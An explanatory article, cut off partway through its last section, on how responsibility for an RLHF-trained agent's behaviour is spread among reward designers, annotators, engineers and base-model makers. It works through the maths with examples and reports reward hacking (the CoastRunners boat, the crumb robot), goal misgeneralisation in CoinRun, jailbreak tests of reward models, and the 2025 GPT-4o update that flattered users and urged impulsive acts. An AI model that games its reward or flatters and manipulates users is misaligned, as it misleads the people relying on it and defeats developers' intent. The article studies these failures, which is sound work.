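# Who is responsible for what an AI agent does when its reward function is learned from human feedback

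## How is a reward learned from people, and what does responsibility mean here?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems. People judge samples of a system's behaviour, a program turns their judgements into a score, and developers train the system further to raise that score. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-3, a model that only continued text, to follow instructions. Developers now use the method for chatbots and for AI agents, programs that take a series of actions towards a goal.

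In older reinforcement learning, a programmer wrote the reward function by hand, so anyone who disliked the result knew whose rule to examine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), no one person writes the whole function. A company decides what the judges should look for, engineers choose the procedure that turns judgements into a score, and the judges, a few dozen people or more who are mostly strangers to one another, pick the answers they prefer. If the finished agent deletes the wrong files, all of them had some part in it, and it isn't obvious who should answer for the loss.

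### A reward that someone wrote

Suppose a robot clears crumbs from a table. At each moment it is in some state (where it is and where the crumbs are) and can take one of a few actions, which are to move one square, sweep, or empty its tray. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, and before training that policy is close to random. The programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each action or outcome a number. Here the robot gets +1 for every crumb swept into the tray, −0.1 for every move, and zero for anything else. Training means running the robot many times, adding up the rewards from each run, and adjusting the policy so that actions that led to high totals become more likely.

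*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, sets out the standard formal version, in which training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a crumb swept now is worth 1 and a crumb swept ten steps from now is worth about 0.35, so the robot learns to sweep quickly.

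It may also learn to tip out its tray and sweep up the same crumbs again, since it earns points each time. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. In this case, anyone can read the rule, see that it has no penalty for tipping out the tray, and name the person who left the penalty out.

For most jobs, nobody knows how to write such a rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. But people who couldn't write the function can still recognise a clean table, and RLHF builds on that ability.

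### From comparisons to a policy

In RLHF, a person looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and a model learns from many such choices to give out rewards in the person's place. Choosing between two behaviours is easier for people than rewarding each action directly. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that direct rewards fail because people find it hard to give consistent numbers, their time is expensive, and an agent in training needs far more rewards than they could supply.

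Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from human feedback for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence task description, then watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two. They could pick a clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, and the team discarded the pairs they declined. They typically answered in three to five seconds. The policy kept producing new clips while the reward was still being learned, so feedback and training ran in a loop. With about an hour of human time, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

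*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a broad range of requests in ordinary language, producing InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Finally, the model trained on 31,000 more prompts without human labels, using only the reward learned from these rankings. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

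The human judgements from which a reward is learned can be about minor things. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two chatbots' responses to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, though there is no correct answer to check against.

Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when several people judge the same output, the developer must choose how to combine their judgements, for example by taking the majority verdict or keeping the percentage on each side. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so they mostly had no judgements to combine at this stage. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and their differing judgements were combined in the next step, when the reward model was trained on them.

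That step fits the reward model, a reward function learned from data. It is usually a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer and returns a number $r$. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}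 - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. It also doesn't capture why people's choices are split. If 73 people in a hundred prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B, the best-fitting gap is about one point. The gap would be the same if all hundred people wavered, each choosing A 73% of the time. The reward model therefore retains the size of the majority but not the minority's reasons.

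The reward model now takes the place of the programmer's rule, and the policy trains against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the aim of this stage as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ gives. The right-hand term is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model at the start of this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that model's, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model was trained on answers like those of the starting model, and its scores become unreliable for very different answers.

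Rafailov and colleagues also give the exact solution. The ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose a starting model answers some complaint bluntly 80% of the time and politely 20%, and the reward model scores the polite answer one point higher. With $\beta$ at 1, the polite answer rises to about 40%. With $\beta$ at 0.2 it rises to 97%, and with $\beta$ at 5 it rises only to 23%. The people who gave feedback made the same choices in all three cases, but an engineer's choice of $\beta$ determined how strongly their preference for politeness affected the model. The starting model matters as much. If it had been polite only once in a thousand times, a $\beta$ of 1 would have left politeness below three in a thousand. Real training only approximates this solution, but its result still depends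 on the starting model, the reward and $\beta$.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy without a separate reward model. Since the solution above ties each reward to a ratio of probabilities, a developer can adjust the policy directly until it favours the answers people preferred. The comparisons, the starting model and $\beta$ still shape the result, but there is no separate reward model to inspect.

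In 2026, developers still use human comparisons as one of several inputs to training. Coyne calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning a model's outputs with human goals. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that AI-generated text has largely replaced the example answers people used to write, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers the company engages through outside platforms.

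Developers now use other rewards alongside the learned one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists automatic checks, which suit mathematics and code because a program can compare an answer with a known solution, and written rubrics that an AI model applies. Some developers use a learned reward without collecting any human feedback themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, includes a stage called RLHF whose rewards come from another group's published reward model and a hand-written penalty for length. The prompts came from a public collection that also included people's preference labels, but the training did not use them, so any human judgement behind the learned reward came through the other group's model.

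### Who decides what

Ouyang and colleagues state that a model's behaviour depends on the underlying model, the data used to tune it and the method of tuning. People made decisions about each of these. The table lists their roles and who filled each one for InstructGPT.

| Party | What it decides | For InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward designer | The criteria, the labelling instructions, the signals that count and their weights | OpenAI's researchers |
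| Algorithm developer | How feedback becomes a reward model and the reward model a policy, including $\beta$ | OpenAI's researchers |
| Feedback provider | Which of the answers on the screen is better | About 40 contractors, hired on Upwork and through Scale AI |
| Maker of the base model | The text and the training that shaped the model before any feedback | OpenAI, with GPT-3 |
| Deployer | Where the model runs, for whom, with what tools and limits | OpenAI, and customers who built products on its service |
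| User | What to ask for, and what to do with the answer | Customers and the people they served |

One company often fills several of these roles, as OpenAI did here. Its researchers wrote the instructions, answered the contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and decided which criteria took priority when they conflicted. Helpfulness to the user came first in training, but in the final evaluation the researchers asked the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really cared about. The reward designer is responsible for that choice of priorities, even though the contractors rated the answers.

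The roles can also overlap. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, which influenced the situations the reward model learned about, though many of them never rated an answer. The early customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI's own employees. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the researchers gave the feedback themselves for one of the tasks in the 2017 experiments. In *Rufus-Air*, by contrast, the team that trained the policy had no contact with whoever supplied the judgements behind its reward. How much of a comparison counts as the annotator's own decision depends on what the judgement is for, since an annotator may be standing in for the designer, giving evidence, or exercising some authority of their own.

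### What "responsible" can mean

A cook puts peanut oil in a stew, and a guest with an allergy falls ill. The question "Who was responsible?" could mean who caused the illness, who is to blame, whose job it was to prevent it, or who has to pay compensation.

Causal responsibility means having made a difference to an outcome, whether or not one can be blamed for it. The cook, the supplier who delivered the oil and the waiter who carried the plate all have it. Moral responsibility is narrower and means being a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* cautions against inferring moral responsibility from causation, since a young child can cause an outcome without having the capacities that blame requires.

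Philosophers often divide moral responsibility further. An act is *attributable* to a person if it reflects their values or judgement, as when a cook never reads labels because he doesn't care about guests' allergies. A person is *answerable* for an act if others can reasonably ask for the reasons behind it, and *accountable* if others can also fairly blame them, demand an apology or impose a penalty. A person can be answerable without being accountable. If the guest had told the cook that peanuts were fine, the cook should still explain what happened, but he would not owe an apology.

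The duties of a role are forward-looking. A cook has a duty to check ingredients even on days when nobody falls ill, much as a lawyer, in the Encyclopedia's example, has a responsibility to a client. People are often blamed for failing in such a duty. Legal liability concerns what a court can order, and someone can be liable without being to blame. In many legal systems, the restaurant's owner may have to compensate the guest for the cook's mistake, even if the owner wasn't there.

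Moral responsibility usually requires that a person could influence the outcome (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what might follow (the knowledge condition). The Encyclopedia illustrates the knowledge condition with someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person clearly contributed to the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame. In the kitchen, the same is true of a cook whose supplier had labelled peanut oil as sunflower oil. If the label was correct and the cook ignored it, he meets the knowledge condition because he should have known. A dishwasher who recognised the smell of peanuts but had no chance to warn anybody meets the knowledge condition but not the control condition. Philosophers disagree about how much control is enough, and some add a requirement of sourcehood, that the action originate in the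 agent in the right way.

In RLHF, control and knowledge tend to belong to different people. A contractor who prefers a blunt answer contributes one comparison among many thousands and, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, cannot see the settings in which such answers will later appear. The engineer who sets $\beta$ has great influence over how strongly that preference affects the model, but may not have read any of the comparisons. The reward designer knows the criteria better than anyone, but learns how the contractors interpreted them mostly by looking at what the trained model does.

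## Why does a learned reward make the cause of a choice harder to find?

A real agent has gone wrong in much the same way as the invented crumb-sweeping robot. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, although most people take its aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets every time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

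The cause is simple to state. Targets earn points and come back, while finishing earns nothing. The game's makers wrote the scoring rule and placed the targets, and OpenAI's researchers used the score as a reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing. Two parties share the cause even here, but it is easy to see what each did.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. But feedback also replaces a rule that people can read with a network they can't, and it makes many more people part of the explanation for what the agent does.

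### How 60 people in 100 become 98%

Suppose a developer is training a chatbot to which users often show their own short stories. For one story there are two possible replies, one flattering and one candid. A hundred annotators compare them, and 60 prefer the flattering reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model fits these choices best when the gap $\Delta r$ between the two rewards satisfies

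$$\sigma(\Delta r) = 0.6, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta r = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

The developer then trains the policy against this gap. In the ideal solution from Rafailov and colleagues, dividing one reply's probability by the other's cancels the rescaling and leaves the odds:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{flattering})}{\pi(\text{candid})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{flattering})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{candid})} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{flattering})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{candid})} \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

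If the starting model gives each reply half the time, the first factor is 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the chatbot flatters 60% of the time, which matches the annotators' preferences. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and it flatters 98.3% of the time. The table shows how changing one thing at a time affects that figure.

| Change | Flattering replies |
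|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| One annotator switches to the candid reply | 97.4% |
| The engineer sets $\beta$ at 1 | 60% |
| New labelling instructions move the split to 45 against 55 | about 12% |
| The starting model flatters only once in 100 replies | about 37% |

None of the annotators asked for a chatbot that almost always flatters. Forty of them voted against flattery, and any one of the other sixty could have switched sides with hardly any effect. The engineer's choice of $\beta$ had a large effect, but not one specific to flattery, since the same $\beta$ under the new instructions would have produced a chatbot that is candid 88% of the time. The reward designer who wrote the original instructions could point out that, with $\beta$ at 1, the new ones would have reduced flattery only from 60% to 45%. All of this assumes a starting model that already flattered half the time.

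So no single party's decision explains the 98%. It is also hard to divide into shares, because the effects of the annotators' split and $\beta$ depend on each other. If the annotators had split evenly, no value of $\beta$ would have made any difference, and if $\beta$ had been very large, the split would hardly have mattered. The share of the flattery due to $\beta$ alone is therefore undefined without a rule for dividing it.

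This simple case has only two replies and one disagreement, a reward model that fits the votes perfectly, and a policy that reaches the ideal solution. Real training meets none of these conditions, and each difference makes the cause of a choice harder to find.

### One score for people who disagree

A reward model's input doesn't usually include who made a judgement or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". The term covers anything that affects people's feedback but isn't in the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, their mood or carelessness, and the criterion they were applying.

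Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 users in 100 find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each, while it is worth +10 to each of the other 20. On average, showing it is worth +1.2 per user. But a comparison records only which option a person preferred, so the vote is 80 to 20 against, and training teaches the chatbot to leave the information out. The students who needed it also gave feedback, but their votes counted the same as everyone else's, regardless of how much they needed it.

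Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and the reward model is flexible enough to fit any pattern. As a result, an answer's rank can depend on which other answers were included in the comparisons.

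Suppose a rude reply is added to the flattering and candid ones. The 60 annotators who like flattery rank the replies flattering, candid, rude. The other 40 dislike flattery even more than rudeness, so they rank them candid, rude, flattering. The flattering reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The candid reply beats the flattering one 40% of the time and the rude one every time, so its average is 70%. The candid reply now gets the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind and 60 of the 100 annotators still prefer the flattering reply to it.

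The rude reply changed which answer won, and probably no person put it in the pool. In RLHF, annotators mostly compare answers the model has produced, so which answers are in the pool depends on the model and on how the engineers sampled from it. The annotators also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under any Borda count. If the 60 who like flattery falsely ranked the candid reply below the rude one, the candid reply's average would fall to 40% and flattery would win again. Someone tracing the reward back to those votes would find that 60 people had apparently preferred the rude reply to the candid one.

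Raters can also disagree because the developer gave them different instructions. Anthropic has published a set of comparisons in which some raters chose the more helpful and honest reply and others chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each group's choices and a third on both, then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, the one trained on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. The raters who judged harmlessness had done nothing to favour the harmful answers, and those who judged helpfulness were following their instructions. The result depended heavily on the developer's decision to pool the two sets. The developer had a reason to pool them, because the model trained only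 on harmlessness judged helpfulness no better than chance.

Developers can keep some of this information. The same researchers trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number, and the range widens where people or criteria conflict. When they judged each answer by the low end of its range, one version scored the harmful answer higher in only 13.4% of cases, with little loss in its ability to judge helpfulness. A developer can see from a wide range that people disagreed about an answer, but not who disagreed or why.

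### Many rewards fit the same choices

Even if all the annotators agreed, their choices wouldn't settle what they were rewarding. Researchers first met this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions make any given behaviour optimal, always including one that gives zero for everything, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more observations of the same kind don't solve it.

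People also don't behave optimally, which makes the cause of a choice even harder to find. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a combination of a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A woman who always picks the flattering reply may like flattery and choose well, hate flattery and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and click from habit.

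Nobody believes the stranger explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule them out by preferring the simplest one. By a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, an explanation with the wants and the planner both reversed is about as simple as the sensible one, and some of the absurd explanations are simpler. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help either, because an observer has to assume something about how people go wrong and can't get that assumption from the observations. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this kind, and Armstrong and Mindermann therefore do not conclude that people's wants are unknowable.

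The Bradley–Terry model is one such assumption. It treats mistakes as random and more likely when two options are close in value. But an annotator who has a few seconds per comparison and tends to fall for the more confident answer makes systematic mistakes, which the reward model will learn as preferences. If many of the 60 votes for flattery arose this way, part of the cause of the flattery is an engineer's choice of a formula that doesn't account for haste.

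*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains after unlimited comparisons by people who err exactly as the formula assumes. Their errors are useful because the error rate shows how much better one behaviour is than another, while error-free choices would show only which is better. But if people compare complete runs, from start to finish, more than one reward function still fits.

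Suppose the crumb-sweeping robot starts outside the kitchen, with $\gamma$ at 0.9, and its reward is changed so that it gains an extra 0.9 for entering the kitchen, loses 0.1 for each further step there, and loses 1 when it leaves. After discounting, these changes cancel over any complete run, so every comparison and the best policy stay the same. An engineer who inspected the learned reward would still find a bonus for entering the kitchen, and could spend a long time trying to trace it to someone who wanted it.

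That ambiguity misleads investigators but doesn't affect what the robot does. The annotators' comparisons also leave the reward unconstrained in situations that none of the compared runs could have reached, and this can affect the robot's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues point out that if an agent is used in situations very different from those in the data, its learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to extend a pattern in one way rather than another.

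### What the base model brings

In RLHF for language models, much of the learned reward comes from the base model, because engineers usually build the reward model from a language model that has already learned from vast amounts of text.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading, publicly available reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave the models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Earlier work with the same method had compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same human preferences. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom".

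The new study confirmed the pattern with 54 versions of the questions. When the question asked for something good, the Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The team found the same difference in the underlying language models before they became reward models.

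To test whether enough human feedback would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing before it closed. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more in their experiments, and even that many didn't close the gap between either family and Qwen, a third family of models. Two reward models that another group had trained on over 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, though that group's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model. The evidence is limited because the questions called for one-word answers and the team's own models were small. Still, it is hard to attribute the gap to the annotators, because models from both starting points learned from the same choices.

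The base model therefore determines how often the policy flatters before training, as in the last row of the table, and also affects the reward that the policy is trained to increase. A larger $\beta$, which holds the policy closer to its starting point, does not correct the base model's effect on the reward. The people who chose Llama's training text had some influence on which responses a Llama-based reward model scores highly, even if they never saw a comparison or an instruction to annotators.

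### Small errors, magnified

With $\beta$ at 0.1, training turned a 60–40 split into 98–2. It would also amplify a split that arose by chance. Suppose people in general are evenly divided about flattery. More than a third of samples of 100 people would still split 55–45 or wider, either way. If the split is 55–45 for flattery, the chatbot will flatter 88% of the time, partly because of who happened to be available for the work.

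Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training optimises more strongly for an imperfect reward. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true scores. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of the labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the true score. Both scores rose at first, but then the true score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

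For reinforcement learning, the true score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. On this curve, the true score peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. When the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak, the true score has fallen back to where it started.

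Part of the cause is that selecting high-scoring answers also selects for errors in the score. If a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does, then on average half of a high-scoring answer's apparent advantage is error. Gao and colleagues note that this alone would only make the gains smaller than they look. If true quality actually falls, then either the errors don't follow this simple pattern or something else is wrong too. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) suggests an explanation. It defines reward hacking as pursuing a reward that was a reasonable guide within a familiar range of behaviour, but that makes the agent worse at the real objective outside that range. A heavily trained policy gives answers unlike any that the annotators judged, so they never expressed a preference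 for those answers.

The decisions that determine how far training goes therefore matter a great deal, and they are spread among several people. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more generally, the person who decides when to stop has as much influence as the person who sets $\beta$. The amount of feedback matters as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true improvement a given amount of feedback can support. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

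$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Because of the logarithm, the limit rises slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by only about 41%. The theory makes the strong simplification that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve, but the formula fitted the team's experiments closely. In these experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the annotators and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons.

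Aouad and colleagues conclude from this that the permitted divergence should grow in line with $\log M$. A tighter limit wastes some of the feedback, and a looser one risks over-optimisation. An engineer's limit can therefore be sensible or reckless depending on how many comparisons somebody else paid for. If someone cuts the annotation budget without telling the engineer, two decisions that each looked reasonable may together cause over-optimisation.

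The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found by Gao and colleagues also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

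### When the policy pursues something else

Finding the cause of an agent's choice means tracing how people shaped the reward and then how the reward shaped what the agent does. The second step can fail even if the reward is exactly right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

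The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin because both earned the same points in the training levels. Anyone who read only that reward function would have predicted an agent that collects coins. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could later find them anywhere. So the designer of the levels influenced the agent's behaviour as much as the designer of the reward did.

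Sometimes an agent's choice depends on something no one decided. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The team then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. No one had told it that colour mattered more than shape. That preference came from the inductive bias of the network and the training method.

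A flattering chatbot raises the same doubt. It may have learned to praise people's stories, or to agree with whatever the user seems to hope for. Both habits could earn the same reward if users in training only show it short stories. They would lead to different answers when a user who hopes to stop taking a prescribed medicine asks whether it is safe.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against the view that a well-trained agent simply pursues reward, which would mean that its goal is written in the reward function. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would count if it preferred the reward with no pizza to pizza with no reward. He expects that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward itself as their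 main aim. In his account, reward alters the network during training by strengthening whatever led to the reward, which is separate from what the trained network goes on to pursue.

In a later note, Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without a model that predicts what will happen next. That still includes PPO, the algorithm Gao and colleagues used for their reinforcement learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. If an agent predicts the reward of each option and takes the highest, its reward function is a direct guide to its choices. If training has only left it with certain habits, the reward function explains how those habits formed, but a new situation may show that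 they differ from what the function suggests. *Two notions of a goal* adds that acting on goals and having them changed are separate processes only in an agent whose training has ended, because an agent that keeps learning while it works does both at the same time.

### Kind or degree?

Some of these difficulties arise even when the reward isn't learned from people. The CoinRun reward was written by hand and was correct, but the agent still went to the wrong place. OpenAI's researchers could read the CoastRunners scoring rule, but the agent's behavior in the lagoon still surprised them. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves that almost no stand-in for a true reward is safe from exploitation if an agent can adopt any policy, including partly random ones. The proof applies whether a programmer wrote the stand-in or a network learned it.

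Anyone with a copy of a reward model can also examine it by entering two replies and comparing their scores, as Christian and colleagues did for entire vocabularies. A developer can retrain with a different $\beta$, other instructions or another base model, which would produce a real version of the table above. Data attribution methods can estimate which comparisons mattered most, and developers have investigated models already in use, including GPT-4o after an update made it flatter its users. In these respects the difference is one of degree. Finding the cause takes experiments, which can be expensive, where reading the reward function might once have been enough.

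Even so, an investigator learns less from a reward model's score than from a line of code. With the CoastRunners rule, the investigator can read what earned the points and ask somebody why. Querying the chatbot's reward model shows that flattery scores 0.405 higher, but the number would be the same whether 60 people liked flattery, an evenly divided public had produced an unlucky sample, the instructions had steered the annotators, or the gap had come from the base model. Somebody put each term in a hand-written rule, even if they were careless or copied it from elsewhere, whereas nobody decided on 0.405. This looks more like a difference of kind, though a narrow one, because the people who chose the annotators, the instructions, the formula and the base model can each still say what they did and why.

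How much an investigator can find out then depends largely on which records the developer has kept. If they show who labelled what, under which instructions, and with which versions of the models, the investigator can test most rows of the table. The *Rufus-Air* team, which borrowed its reward model from another group, could have tried a different $\beta$ or a different starting model, but it would have needed the other group's data to find out what new instructions to annotators would have changed.

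## What have developers found when they traced a behaviour to its reward?

OpenAI has twice published an account of tracing an odd habit in its models back through their training. In 2025 it investigated an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and in 2026 it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. As the developer, OpenAI had access to the training data, reward signals and successive versions of each model, which outside investigators usually lack.

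### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal helps determine how the model behaves. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also made changes to take better account of fresher data and of memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user.

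Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the new signal from users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, because those ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Two changes that pass separate tests can fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the old rewards score a candid reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and two changes each cut that lead by 0.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a starting model that gives each reply half the time, a model trained on the old rewards flatters less than 1% of the time. Either change alone raises this to 12%, which a tester looking for something else could miss. Both together put the flattering reply 0.1 points ahead, and the model flatters 73% of the time. Undoing either change would bring the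 figure back to 12%, so here too no single decision explains the flattery.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the new version because users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

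OpenAI explains the release decision in more detail than the cause. It gives no figures for the weights of the signals and does not report retraining the model without the users' ratings, so its diagnosis is plausible but unproven. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

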